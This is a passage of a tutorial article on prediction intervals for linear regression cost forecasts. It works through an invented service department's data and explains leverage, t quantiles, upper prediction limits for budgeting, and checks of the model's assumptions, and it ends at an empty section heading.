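# Prediction intervals for linear regression forecasts, and budgeting from the upper limit

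## Why a regression forecast is almost never exactly right

Linear regression describes how one quantity changes with another by fitting a straight line to past observations. Budget planners use it to forecast costs. They fit a line to past costs and a measure of workload, then read off the cost for next year's workload. This cost is the point forecast, and the actual cost will almost always differ from it. A prediction interval is a range built to contain one future observation with a stated probability. A planner who wants the budget to cover the actual cost can set it at the upper end of this range.

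Many organisations use only a single-number forecast. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that a point forecast gives no guide to its own accuracy. He describes a sales manager who wants one target figure for demand rather than a range. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make, and can lose money by making too much or too little. A department head setting a budget is in the same position.

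### Fitting the line

This example uses an invented department that answers service calls. Over ten past years, its workload x, in thousands of calls, ranged from 1 to 10, and its cost y ranged from 113 to 204. Costs here and below are in thousands of dollars unless a dollar sign appears.

| Workload x | Cost y | Cost on the fitted line | Residual | Squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
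| 1 | 113 | 110 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 114 | 120 | −6 | 36 |
| 3 | 134 | 130 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 139 | 140 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 155 | 150 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 152 | 160 | −8 | 64 |
| 7 | 174 | 170 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 179 | 180 | −1 | 1 |
| 9 | 186 | 190 | −4 | 16 |
| 10 | 204 | 200 | 4 | 16 |

The workload is the predictor and the cost is the response. Cost clearly tends to rise with workload, but the year with 6 thousand calls cost less than the year with 5 thousand. Penn State's *Simple Linear Regression* contrasts this kind of relationship with a deterministic one, such as the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit, where every point falls on the line and so the line gives the exact value.

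A residual is the difference between an observed value and the value the fitted line gives for it. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from canceling. For example, the residuals from a flat line at the average cost, 155, add up to zero, even though that line would give a very poor forecast for a year with 12 thousand calls.

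Two formulas from calculus give the best line directly. The slope is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (x − x̄)², where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the predictor and the response. Here x̄ is 5.5 and ȳ is 155, the two sums are 825 and 82.5, and the slope is 10. The intercept is ȳ minus the slope times x̄, or 155 − 55 = 100. So the fitted line is

y = 100 + 10x,

and its squared residuals sum to 200. Any other line does worse. The line y = 95 + 11x, for instance, looks reasonable on a plot, but its squared residuals sum to 285.

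The slope means that each additional thousand calls goes with about $10,000 of additional cost. The $100,000 intercept can't safely be read as a fixed cost, because the department has never had a year without calls. In Penn State's example of the same problem, a line fitted to the heights and weights of ten students gives a weight of −267 pounds at a height of zero.

The residual standard deviation, s, measures the typical size of a residual. It is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, where n is the number of observations:

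s = √(200 / 8) = 5.

The divisor is 8 rather than 10 because two numbers, the intercept and the slope, have already been estimated from the data. With only two years of data, the line would pass through both points and both residuals would be zero, so the planner could not use them to estimate the scatter.

Software also reports R², the share of the variation in the response that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the ten costs from their average sum to 8,450, and their squared distances from the line sum to 200, so R² is 1 − 200/8,450 = 0.976. A high R² does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Penn State plots two data sets with the same sum of squared residuals, 1,708.5. The first has a shallow slope and an R² of 0.065, and the second has a steep slope and an R² of about 0.80, though the points lie equally far from the line in both. The useful number for a budget is s, because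 it is in dollars.

### The true line and the fitted line

The department expects 12 thousand calls next year, so the point forecast is 100 + 10 × 12 = 220. One reason this forecast could be wrong is that the planner calculated it from a line fitted to past data, which may differ from the true regression line.

Each workload, such as 12 thousand calls, has an average cost across every year the department could possibly have with that workload. If these averages fall on a straight line, that line is the true line, which statisticians call the population regression line. The cost in any actual year is the value on the true line plus an error for that year. We can't observe the true line. The fitted line is an estimate of it from ten years of data, and ten other years would have produced a somewhat different estimate.

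The standard model adds four assumptions, which Penn State abbreviates as LINE:

- **L**inear: the average cost at each workload lies on a straight line.
- **I**ndependent: the error in one year has no bearing on the error in another.
- **N**ormal: the errors at each workload follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.
- **E**qual variance: the errors spread equally widely at every workload.

Least squares doesn't need these assumptions to produce a line. Some straight line always comes closest to the data, however silly a straight line may be for them (Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, 2015). Getting a fit from the software is therefore no evidence that the assumptions hold.

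### Where the error comes from

Forecasters classify the sources of error in different ways. Nau (2014), in *Principles and risks of forecasting*, lists three: intrinsic risk, parameter risk and model risk. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, lists five, partly because it distinguishes between a model that was wrong from the start and an economy that changes during the forecast period. For a budget built on one predictor, it is useful to distinguish four sources: scatter around the true line, error in the estimated line, error in the predictor's future value, and a wrong model.

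Individual results would scatter around the regression line even if everything else were perfect. Two of the ten students in Penn State's data are 71 inches tall, but one weighs 156 pounds and the other 169, so no line based on height can be right about both. Similarly, two years with equal numbers of calls can differ in cost because of a flu outbreak or a new supplier contract. More years of data won't remove this scatter. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* gives an example in which mean skin cancer mortality at 40 degrees north is known to be exactly 150 deaths per 10 million people, with a standard deviation of 20. Most individual places at that latitude would still fall anywhere between 110 and 190. A better predictor can help. Nau notes that some apparent noise may be a pattern that additional explanatory variables would pick up.

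The estimated line has some error because it is based on only ten years of data. The standard error of the slope, meaning its typical error, is s divided by the square root of 82.5, or about 0.55, compared with a slope of 10. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, here a workload of 5.5 and a cost of 155, so a change in slope tilts the line around that point. At a workload of 12, which is 6.5 above the average, a slope error of 0.55 moves the forecast by 3.6. Nau says that this kind of error is usually much smaller than the scatter if the model is correct, but it is not much smaller here because there are so few years and the workload is so far from the average. Forty years of data with the same spread of workloads would halve the slope's standard error, but Nau cautions that the extra years may come from a time when the department worked differently.

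The forecast of 220 also assumes that 12 thousand calls will come in. If 13 thousand come in, the line gives 230, so the forecast is 10 too low before any scatter. Each thousand calls adds 10 to the predicted cost, so if the workload estimate is typically off by 500 calls, the cost forecast is typically off by 5 for this reason alone, as much as the scatter contributes. If the workload estimate is typically off by a thousand calls, and its error is independent of the scatter, the two combine to a typical error of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.

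Economists have known about this problem since at least 1971, when Feldstein's *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models* took up the case of predictors whose future values are themselves random. *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* (2000) reported that most business-forecasting software still supplied only the standard formula, which leaves out the error in forecasting the predictors and can seriously understate the total forecast error. Tashman (2018) was still warning readers about this omission in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*. The standard formula is fine when the planner controls the predictor or knows it in advance, as with a contracted number of service visits, but a planner neither controls the number of incoming calls nor knows it in advance.

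The wrong model is the hardest of the four to deal with. Suppose the present staff can handle 10 thousand calls, and beyond that the department pays overtime, so each further thousand costs 15 instead of 10. The average cost at 12 thousand calls is then 230. The ten years of data would not show this, since s and R² would be exactly the same. A workload of 12 lies outside the observed range of 1 to 10, and OpenStax's *Predictions and Prediction Intervals* advises against predicting there at all. Its example is a line fitted to the heights of boys aged 3 to 10, which would give an absurd height for a man of 25. Planners often have no choice, because a growing department's workload next year is usually beyond anything in its records. Extending the line from 10 to 12 is a much milder step than extending it from 10 to 25, but it still assumes that costs follow the same line past 10, which planners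 cannot check with the data they have.

Nau thinks model error is usually the most serious kind, and it has no standard error because calculating any standard error assumes the model is correct. His example is the number of new single-family homes started each month in the United States. He fitted a standard seasonal model to the figures from 1991 to 2005 and projected four years ahead, with 95% limits that looked reasonable. The forecasts did well for five months of 2006, and then housing starts collapsed. Records back to 1959 contained several earlier downturns, so looking at a longer period would have given some warning.

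Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper examined ten econometric models that had been candidates for forecasting the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. The ten forecasts often differed widely, and none of their prediction intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall forecast variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts report. Oil prices over a decade are an extreme case, so the 20% is not a reliable guide for a department's budget for next year.

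For these reasons, s = 5 is an optimistic estimate of next year's error. It describes only the data used to fit the line, according to teaching notes from Portland State University. Chatfield reports that forecast errors on new data typically have a larger variance than the residuals, sometimes much larger. In one set of experiments with neural networks, the standard deviation of the forecast errors was typically about twice that of the residuals. A straight line has only two adjustable constants, so it can't overfit as much as a neural network. Doubling s would therefore probably be too pessimistic for the department, but 5 is still closer to a minimum than to the error it should expect.

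### The chance of hitting the forecast

Now suppose that only one of the four sources of error remains, normal scatter with a standard deviation of 5. The planner knows the true line, which gives 220 at a workload of 12, and knows that the workload will be exactly 12. The forecast of 220 will still almost certainly miss the exact value.

In the model, cost is a continuous variable, which can take any value in a range. eCampusOntario's *Introduction to Continuous Random Variables* explains that probability for such a variable is an area under a curve. An interval has width and therefore area, but a single value, whether 220 or any other number, has no width, so its probability is zero. Statlect's *Absolutely continuous random variable* points out that events of probability zero still happen all the time, because the variable must take one of its possible values.

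Real accounts are in dollars and cents, so the probability of hitting the forecast exactly is not quite zero. Under the same normal curve, the chance that the cost rounds to $220,000 is about 1 in 12,500.

A fairer test is whether the forecast comes close. An outcome within $1,000 of the $220,000 forecast is within 0.2 standard deviations of it. The table in O'Reilly's *Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* gives 0.5793 as the probability of falling below +0.2, so the probability of falling between −0.2 and +0.2 is 2 × 0.5793 − 1, or about 16%. The same calculation gives 38% for landing within $2,500 of the forecast and 68% for landing within $5,000. For outcomes to land within $1,000 even half the time, the scatter would have to be about $1,500 instead of $5,000. The ten past years fit these probabilities fairly well. None fell exactly on the line, and two came within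 $1,000 of it.

No other single number is more likely to be close to the actual cost than the forecast. The normal curve is highest in the middle, at the forecast, so an interval centered there is more likely to contain the cost than any other interval of the same width.

### What the point forecast is good for

The figure of 220 is both the best estimate of the average cost of years with 12 thousand calls and the best single guess for next year. The Gauss-Markov theorem, cited in course notes from Purdue University, supports its use as an estimate of the average. The theorem applies when the straight-line model is right and the errors are uncorrelated with equal variance. Least squares is then unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average, and it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the observed costs. The errors do not need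 to be normal.

The average is a poor choice for a budget that has to cover the actual cost. When errors are symmetric, a budget set at the average of 220 falls short in about half of all years. In the department's records, five of the ten costs lie above the regression line, by 4 on average.

The distribution of costs is often not symmetric. Chatfield notes that annual economic figures that grow steadily and cannot fall below zero tend to have residuals skewed to the right, with a few large positive ones. The average is then usually above the median. A budget set at the average is enough somewhat more than half the time, but the overruns tend to be bigger. Whether or not costs are skewed, a department that cannot accept an overrun nearly every other year has to budget above 220.

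## Building the prediction interval step by step

The amount to budget above 220 depends on the likely size of the forecast error. The standard prediction interval covers two of the four sources of error, the scatter around the true line and the error in the fitted line. A planner who uses it assumes that next year's workload will be 12 thousand calls and that the straight-line model is right.

### The variance of the forecast error

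Let x0 be next year's workload, y0 the actual cost and ŷ0 the point forecast. Let μ0 be the cost on the true line at x0. The actual cost is μ0 plus next year's scatter, ε0, so the forecast error is

y0 − ŷ0 = ε0 − (ŷ0 − μ0).

The forecast error (actual cost minus forecast) is next year's scatter around the true line minus the error of the fitted line. If the scatter adds 4 to next year's cost and the fitted line is 3 too high at 12 thousand calls, the actual cost is 1 above the forecast.

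These two errors are independent, because the error of the fitted line comes only from the scatter in the ten past years, while ε0 is the error in a year that hasn't happened yet. *Predicting a Future Observation*, a set of teaching notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, makes the same argument for a simpler forecast, the average of past observations. The argument depends on the model's assumption that errors in different years are independent, so it fails if one expensive year tends to follow another.

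The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The scatter has variance σ², where σ is the standard deviation of costs around the true line. σ is unknown, and s is our estimate of it. The remaining step is to find the variance of the fitted line.

The variance of the fitted line is easiest to find if we write the line as a + b(x − x̄), as *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (Fisher, 1925) does. Here a is the average cost and b is the slope. For the department this is 155 + 10(x − 5.5), the same line as 100 + 10x. An error in a moves the whole line up or down. Since a is the average of n costs, each with variance σ², its variance is σ²/n.

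An error in the slope b tilts the line. The slope is a weighted sum of the costs, with weights (x − x̄)/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of squared deviations of x from its mean. The squares of these weights add up to 1/Sxx, so the variance of b is σ²/Sxx. The forecast multiplies b by x0 − x̄, so the slope contributes σ²(x0 − x̄)²/Sxx to the forecast's variance.

The errors in a and b are uncorrelated, because their covariance is σ²/n times the sum of the slope's weights, and those weights sum to zero. So their variances add too, and the variance of the fitted line at x0 is σ²h0, where

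h0 = 1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx.

Statisticians call h0 the leverage. The variance of the whole forecast error is

σ² + σ²h0 = σ²(1 + h0).

For the department, x̄ is 5.5 and Sxx is 82.5. At 12 thousand calls,

h0 = 1/10 + 6.5²/82.5 = 0.100 + 0.512 = 0.612.

About 62% of the forecast variance therefore comes from scatter around the line, 6% from uncertainty in the line's height and 32% from uncertainty in its slope. At the average workload of 5.5, uncertainty in the slope has no effect, so h0 is only 0.1.

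Leverage also measures how heavily the forecast depends on particular years. The forecast for 12 thousand calls is a weighted sum of the ten past costs, and h0 is the sum of the squared weights. The year with 10 thousand calls has a weight of 0.45, and the year with 1 thousand has a weight of −0.25. If the 10-thousand-call year had cost 10 more, perhaps because of an expensive repair, the forecast for next year would be 4.5 higher. In a forecast for 5.5 thousand calls, every year has a weight of 0.1.

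Leverage also explains why past residuals understate forecast errors even when the model is right. Each past cost helped to determine the line, so it pulled the line toward itself. The variance of a past residual is therefore σ²(1 − h), where h is the leverage at that year's workload, while the variance of a forecast error at the same workload is σ²(1 + h). At 10 thousand calls h is 0.345, so the standard deviation is 0.81σ for a past residual and 1.16σ for a forecast error. The ten past leverages add up to 2, so the squared residuals sum on average to 8σ² rather than 10σ². Dividing their sum by n − 2 instead of n corrects for this.

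### Why the multiplier comes from the t distribution

The forecast error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ√(1 + h0), and 95% of such errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. If the planner knew σ, they could therefore calculate the 95% prediction interval directly as the forecast ± 1.96σ√(1 + h0).

The planner has only s, and ten years of data give an imprecise estimate of σ. In 95% of samples like this one, s falls between 0.52 and 1.48 times σ, so an s of 5 is compatible with any σ from about 3.4 to 9.6. An interval built with 1.96 and s would be too narrow when s is low, and the extra coverage when s is high wouldn't fully offset the loss.

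The solution is to work out the distribution of the forecast error divided by its estimated standard deviation:

T = (y0 − ŷ0) / (s√(1 + h0)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by σ makes the numerator a standard normal variable and the denominator s/σ. The sum of the squared residuals, divided by σ², follows the chi-squared distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 2 independent squared standard normal variables. So the distribution of s/σ depends only on n.

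The numerator and denominator are also independent. When errors are normal, the residuals are independent of both the average cost and the fitted slope, so s is independent of the fitted line's error. It is also independent of next year's scatter. A standard normal variable divided by an independent s/σ follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution doesn't depend on the true line or σ, so a planner can use it without knowing either.

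The degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating σ, so they equal the divisor in s. Each additional predictor lowers that number by one. Penn State's lesson for several predictors, *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, gives n − (k + 1) degrees of freedom for k predictors, so a second predictor would leave the department with 7.

This derivation depends on normal errors more than most regression results do. An average of many costs tends toward a normal distribution even when the individual costs aren't normally distributed, which makes inferences about the regression line less sensitive to non-normal errors. But next year's cost is a single observation, and no amount of past data will change the shape of its distribution, as WPI points out.

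### The interval and the upper limit

Since T lies between −t and t with a probability that the t distribution supplies, the two-sided prediction interval is

ŷ0 ± t × s√(1 + h0).

For a 95% interval, t is the 97.5% quantile, because 2.5% of the probability lies beyond each end. With 8 degrees of freedom it is 2.306. The standard error of the forecast at 12 thousand calls is 5 × √1.612 = 6.35, so the interval is

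220 ± 2.306 × 6.35 = 220 ± 14.6,

or 205.4 to 234.6.

A budget can only run short on one side, so the planner needs an upper prediction limit:

ŷ0 + t × s√(1 + h0),

where t is now the quantile for the chosen probability itself. For 90% it is 1.397, which gives an upper limit of 228.9. For 95% it is 1.860, which gives 231.8. The top of the two-sided 95% interval, 234.6, is a 97.5% upper limit, and a planner who mistakes it for the 95% limit will set aside almost $3,000 more than intended.

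The interval is narrower near the middle of the data. At 5.5 thousand calls, the standard error is 5 × √1.1 = 5.24 and the 95% interval is 155 ± 12.1. The upper and lower limits, plotted against workload, form two curves that are closest together at the average workload and spread apart on both sides. This widening does not account for the possibility that the true relationship bends beyond 10 thousand calls.

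A common shortcut is to take 220 ± 1.96s, or 210.2 to 229.8. It leaves out the error of the fitted line and treats s as if it were σ. Using the correct standard error with the normal multiplier would give 220 ± 12.4, so leverage and the t quantile each account for roughly half of the shortfall in width. The shortcut's limits lie 1.96/√1.612, or 1.54, standard errors from the forecast, and T, which follows a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, stays within 1.54 of zero about 84% of the time. So this "95%" interval misses the cost about 16% of the time, and the cost exceeds its upper limit about 8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

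The chance that the cost lands within $1,000 of the forecast also falls, from 16% when the true line and σ are both known to about 12% when both are estimated.

Most statistical software does this arithmetic, though some programs report only the standard error of the fitted line, s√h0, which is 3.91 here. The standard error of the forecast is then √(s² + 3.91²) = √(25 + 15.3) = 6.35. For a spreadsheet or several predictors, the course notes *Prediction interval (PI) for Y given x* give the leverage as bᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹b. The matrix X has one row per past year, containing a 1 and the workload, and b contains a 1 and the new workload. For the department, this is 505/825 = 0.612, as before.

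Cost analysts in engineering use the same formula. Book (2012), in *Prediction Bounds for General-Error-Regression Cost-Estimating Relationships*, gives data on seven radars with diameters from 7.9 to 23.6 feet. A cost-estimating relationship is a regression equation that predicts the cost of a new system from a feature such as its size. For these radars, the least-squares estimate of cost in thousands of dollars is −4.348 + 1.0187 times the diameter in feet, so the forecast for a 20-foot radar is $16,000. The residual standard deviation is $2,750 and the leverage is 0.31, so with 5 degrees of freedom the 80% prediction interval is $11,400 to $20,700. Even at 80%, the upper limit is 29% above the forecast. Book warns that exact formulas of this kind exist only for ordinary least squares, and he uses simulation for lines fitted in other ways.

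### The interval for the average cost

Regression software often reports a second interval alongside the prediction interval. The confidence interval for the mean is a range for μ0, the average cost of all years with a given workload. Its formula leaves out the scatter of the individual year:

ŷ0 ± t × s√h0.

At 12 thousand calls this is 220 ± 2.306 × 3.91, or 211.0 to 229.0. This interval is right for testing, for example, whether departments with 12 thousand calls cost more than 210 on average. It is too narrow for next year's budget, because next year's cost will fall inside it only about 81% of the time. Using the confidence interval for a budget is a worse mistake in the middle of the data. At 5.5 thousand calls the 95% confidence interval is 155 ± 3.6, and a single year's cost has about an even chance of falling outside it.

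Measurements of iron ore also show the difference between confidence and prediction intervals. In *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) use sixteen measurements of the iron content of an ore powder that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells in 100-gram units as a reference material. The measurements average 67.10%, with a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 66.85% to 67.35%. For one further measurement, the prediction formula gives an interval about four times as wide, from about 66.1% to 68.1%. Someone certifying the whole batch needs the confidence interval, while a customer who wants to know what a single new measurement may show needs the prediction interval.

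NIST's *Prediction Limits* gives a formula that links the prediction and confidence intervals. It gives an interval for the average of m new observations from a population with a constant mean, with 1/n + 1/m under the square root. When m is 1, this is the prediction interval for a single observation. As m grows, the new observations' scatter averages out, so 1/m shrinks toward zero and the result approaches the confidence interval. In regression, the corresponding expression is 1/m + h0 when all the new observations have the same predictor value.

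### What more data can shrink

More years of data would narrow the department's intervals by reducing the leverage and bringing the t quantile closer to the normal one. The table assumes s stays at 5 and the workloads keep the same average and spread. Its last two columns give half the width of each 95% interval at 12 thousand calls.

| Years of data | Degrees of freedom | 97.5% t quantile | Prediction interval, ± | Confidence interval for the mean, ± |
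| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 3.182 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.306 | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 28 | 2.048 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | Normal distribution | 1.960 | 9.8 | 0 |

With more years of data, the confidence interval's width approaches zero, but the prediction interval can't fall below ±9.8 because next year's value will still vary around the line. Going from five years of data to ten reduces the prediction interval's half-width by 9.1, while adding another twenty years reduces it by only 3.4 more.

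Very small samples can make the interval almost useless. In an example from WPI, a researcher measures the blood sugar of four diabetic rats with an artificial pancreas and gets 266, 149, 161 and 220. With 3 degrees of freedom, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth rat is 5.6 to 392.4. The normal multiplier would give a range of about 80 to 318, which looks more reasonable but treats a standard deviation estimated from four rats as exact.

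With more data, having to estimate the mean and standard deviation makes little difference to the interval. At 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude in its skin cancer data, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* reports a 95% interval of 111.2 to 188.9 deaths per 10 million people. That is almost the same as the range of 110 to 190 for a known mean and standard deviation.

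The workloads in the new data matter as well as the number of years. Suppose the department records one year with 12 thousand calls and then forecasts another year with the same workload. The leverage falls from 0.61 to 0.38. With years spread like the original ten, the department would need about six more to achieve the same reduction. A few records from a larger department may therefore help more than old records of quiet years, provided the larger department's costs follow the same line.

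### What 95% means

If a thousand departments had the same true line, σ and ten workloads, their costs would still scatter differently around that line. Each department could fit a line to its ten years, calculate a 95% prediction interval for 12 thousand calls, and then record its cost for one more year at that workload. The intervals would differ because the fitted lines and values of s would differ, but about 950 of them would contain their own department's next cost. WPI defines the level of a prediction interval as the share of intervals that contain the new observation when both the sample and the new observation vary.

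The coverage of a method is the share of future values that fall inside the intervals it produces. For any one department, the chance that its interval will contain next year's cost may be higher or lower than 95%. For example, the interval from 205.4 to 234.6 will contain 99.7% of future costs at 12 thousand calls if the true average cost at that workload is 220 and σ is 5, as estimated, but only 89% if the true average is 226 and σ is 7. Ten years of data are too few to rule out either case. The 95% is an average over such possibilities, in which many intervals that are wider than necessary offset a smaller number that are much too narrow.

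Some users want a guarantee about the particular interval they have. A tolerance interval comes closer to this. It has two percentages, the share of the population it should contain and the confidence that it contains at least that share. For a budget, the equivalent is an upper tolerance limit. To be 95% confident of covering at least 90% of all years with 12 thousand calls, the department would need about 236, compared with 228.9 for the 90% upper prediction limit.

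The difference is protection against an unlucky sample. At this workload, only about 69% of ten-year samples would produce a 90% upper prediction limit that covers at least 90% of years. In the other 31%, the limit would be too low. That would matter to a funding agency that uses these ten years to set one fixed allowance for decades. A department setting next year's budget needs the money to suffice once, so it needs a probability that already includes the chance of an unlucky sample. The prediction limit is therefore the better match for a yearly budget.

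### The Bayesian reading

Stoudt and colleagues explain that, on the classical view, an interval's level describes how the procedure performs in the long run and guarantees nothing about the interval from one sample. They add that people very often misunderstand this. Under this repeated-sampling definition, it isn't strictly correct to say that next year's cost has a 95% probability of falling between 205.4 and 234.6, although most people will read the interval that way.

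In a Bayesian analysis the natural reading is correct, and a standard prior gives identical limits. A prior is a distribution that expresses what the planner considers plausible before seeing the data. The standard flat prior treats all values of the intercept, the slope and the logarithm of σ as equally plausible. Given the ten years of data and any value of σ, the average cost at 12 thousand calls has a normal distribution with mean 220 and variance 0.612σ². Next year's scatter adds σ² to the variance, so next year's cost is normally distributed with mean 220 and variance 1.612σ².

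The planner still doesn't know σ, but given the data and the prior, 200/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. Averaging the normal curves for next year's cost over the possible values of σ, weighted by this distribution, gives a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, centred on 220 and scaled by 6.35. Its middle 95% runs from 205.4 to 234.6.

So a planner who accepts the flat prior can say that next year's cost has a 95% probability of falling within the interval. The prior is questionable because it treats a slope of −1,000 as no less plausible than a slope of 10, although everyone in the department knows that more calls don't make the service cheaper. This hardly matters with ten reasonably tidy data points, because they already rule out absurd slopes. Knowing the slope would matter much more. If a contract fixed the cost of each additional thousand calls at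 exactly 10, the planner would not need to estimate the slope, and the interval would narrow from 220 ± 14.6 to 220 ± 11.2.

### History of the formula

The flat prior is as old as the published theory of the normal linear model. According to *Fisher and Regression* (Aldrich, 2005), Carl Friedrich Gauss's first treatment, in 1809, assumed normal errors and a uniform prior, and derived least squares as the most probable answer. For another century, the theory lacked a correct way to handle a standard deviation estimated from a small sample.

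The usual method was to put s in place of σ and look up the normal table. In 1908 William Gosset, writing as Student, objected in *The Probable Error of a Mean* that s becomes less reliable as the number of experiments falls, until the resulting judgments may be "altogether misleading". Many chemical, biological and agricultural experiments were too expensive to repeat often, so experimenters had to estimate both the average and its margin of error from a few results. Gosset calculated the first four moments of s² and saw that they matched a known family of curves, though he admitted that he had no proof that this was the right distribution. He then showed that the squared error of the average is uncorrelated with s², and derived the distribution of the error divided by s, which is the t distribution in slightly different units.

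Ronald Fisher extended the method to regression. Aldrich credits him with joining Gauss's theory of errors to Karl Pearson's separate theory of correlation. Fisher made the connection in 1922 when he realized that the distribution associated with a regression coefficient is the same whether a researcher chooses the x values or observes them. The department depends on this result because it didn't choose its workloads. Fisher's 1925 textbook gave all the parts the prediction interval needs, namely the variances of the average and the slope, the divisor n − 2, and the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

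Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling put limits around an entire regression line in 1929. Their band, as LibreTexts' *The Working Hotelling Bands* describes it, gives simultaneous confidence intervals for the average response at every value of the predictor, so it has to be wider than a confidence interval for one workload. For the department at 12 thousand calls, the band is ±11.7 and the ordinary confidence interval is ±9.0. The band is still narrower than the ±14.6 for next year's actual cost because it concerns averages. The encyclopedia entry *Schultz, Henry* lists the economist's paper on forecasts, *The Standard Error of a Forecast From a Curve*, under 1930.

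Fisher (1935), in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, considered "an additional observation, x, not yet made". For a sample from a single normal population, he divided the difference between the new observation and the sample average by the estimated standard error of that difference. The ratio follows Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, one more than in regression because there is no slope to estimate. Once the sample has been observed, the only unknown in the ratio is the future observation, so Fisher read its probability distribution from the t table. He called this a fiducial distribution and insisted that it was not Bayesian, since it used no prior. In his view, choosing a prior to make a Bayesian calculation give the same numbers would only obscure the difference between the two kinds of statement.

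## Checking whether the interval can be trusted

A budget set at the 90% upper limit of 228.9 has a 10% chance of an overrun only if costs follow a straight line and the errors are normal, independent and equally spread. A planner can check much of this by plotting the ten residuals. The first thing to check is whether the relation is straight, because fitting a line to a curved relation can make the errors look correlated or unequally spread when they are neither.

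### A curved relation

If the true relation is curved, the residuals plotted against workload form long runs of one sign. When cost rises increasingly fast with workload, the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. The fitted line is then too low beyond the data, and so is the upper limit. When cost levels off, the signs reverse and the upper limit is too high. The department's residuals change sign eight times from the quietest year to the busiest, so they show no long runs.

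A more formal check adds the square of the workload as a second predictor. Its coefficient is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.23, which gives no sign of a bend but doesn't rule one out. A planner who keeps the squared term gets a forecast of 222.8 at 12 thousand calls and a 90% upper limit of 237.4, which is $8,500 higher than the limit from the straight line.

The difference grows quickly outside the data. At x0 = 20, twice the largest workload on record, the leverage is 0.1 + 14.5²/82.5 = 2.65, and the 95% interval is

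300 ± 2.306 × 5√3.65 = 300 ± 22.0.

The straight-line interval allows for error in the slope, but not for curvature in the true relationship. Adding a squared term to the regression gives an interval of 317 ± 113. If overtime cost 15 per thousand calls beyond 10 thousand, the average cost at 20 thousand calls would be 350, above the straight-line interval's upper limit of 322.

When the residuals show a curve, the solution is to fit a curve instead of a straight line. Accounting for a bend beyond the range of the data requires other information, such as the overtime rate or the costs of a larger department.

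### Scatter that grows with workload

If scatter grows with workload, the residual plot has a funnel shape. A single s then averages the small errors of quiet years with the large errors of busy ones, so the upper limit is too high for a quiet year and too low for a busy one. Casual Inference's *Flexible prediction intervals* shows this with simulated sales from 250 shops, where the ordinary 90% limits are visibly too wide for the smallest shops and too narrow for the largest.

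The department's squared residuals sum to 87 in the five quietest years and 113 in the five busiest, which is no real difference. If the scatter were instead proportional to workload and s were still 5, the standard deviation at 12 thousand calls would be nearly 10, and a budget set at the 90% limit would be enough in a little under 80% of years.

The usual fix is weighted least squares, which divides each squared residual by the variance expected at that workload, so that noisy years count for less. The interval then uses the variance expected at the new workload. Book considers a constant standard error adequate unless the cost estimates range over a factor of ten or more, and the department's largest cost is less than twice its smallest. Over a tenfold range, such as $100,000 to $1 million, a constant standard error of $50,000 would be half of the smallest cost and a twentieth of the largest.

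### Skewed costs

A few large positive residuals and many small negative ones indicate errors skewed to the right. How much this skew affects an upper limit depends on the limit's level. For example, errors from an exponential distribution are strongly skewed. If their limits are set from the normal table with the correct mean and standard deviation, costs exceed the 99% limit 3.6% of the time instead of 1%, the 95% limit about 7% of the time instead of 5%, and the 90% limit 10.2% of the time instead of 10%. This is one reason to accept Chatfield's preference for two-sided intervals of 90% or 80%, whose upper ends are 95% and 90% limits.

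The standard repair is to fit the line to the logarithm of cost. The department's largest residuals are negative, so it has no need of this, but its numbers show the method. Least squares on the natural logarithms gives

ln y = 4.664 + 0.0657x,

with a residual standard deviation of 0.0368. In dollars, the fitted cost is about 106 × 1.068^x, so each additional thousand calls raises cost by 6.8% rather than by a fixed amount.

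At 12 thousand calls, the forecast on the log scale is 5.4526. The leverage is still 0.612, so the standard error is 0.0368 × √1.612 = 0.0467. The 90% upper limit is 5.4526 + 1.397 × 0.0467 = 5.5178, which converts back to a cost of e^5.5178 = 249.1. The converted limit keeps its 90% probability because a cost is below 249.1 exactly when its logarithm is below 5.5178. The 95% interval converts to 209.5 to 259.9, which extends further above the forecast than below it, as it should for skewed costs.

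The forecast converts to e^5.4526 = 233.4, but this is the median cost, not the mean. Half of the possible costs lie on each side of it before and after conversion, but the large costs pull the mean upward. If the errors are normal on the log scale with standard deviation σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. Here that adds only about $160, but with σ = 0.5 it would add 13%. Chatfield says forecasters rarely make this correction. A planner who adds up converted forecasts for many departments without correcting them will underestimate the average total.

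Taking logarithms also changed the line into a curve, which is why the forecast rose from 220 to 233.4. Book describes methods, going back to work by Robert Wedderburn in 1974, that let a planner keep a straight line and still measure each error as a percentage of the estimate. For Book's seven radars, a line fitted this way gives $17,100 for a 20-foot radar, compared with $16,000 from ordinary least squares.

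### Errors that carry over from year to year

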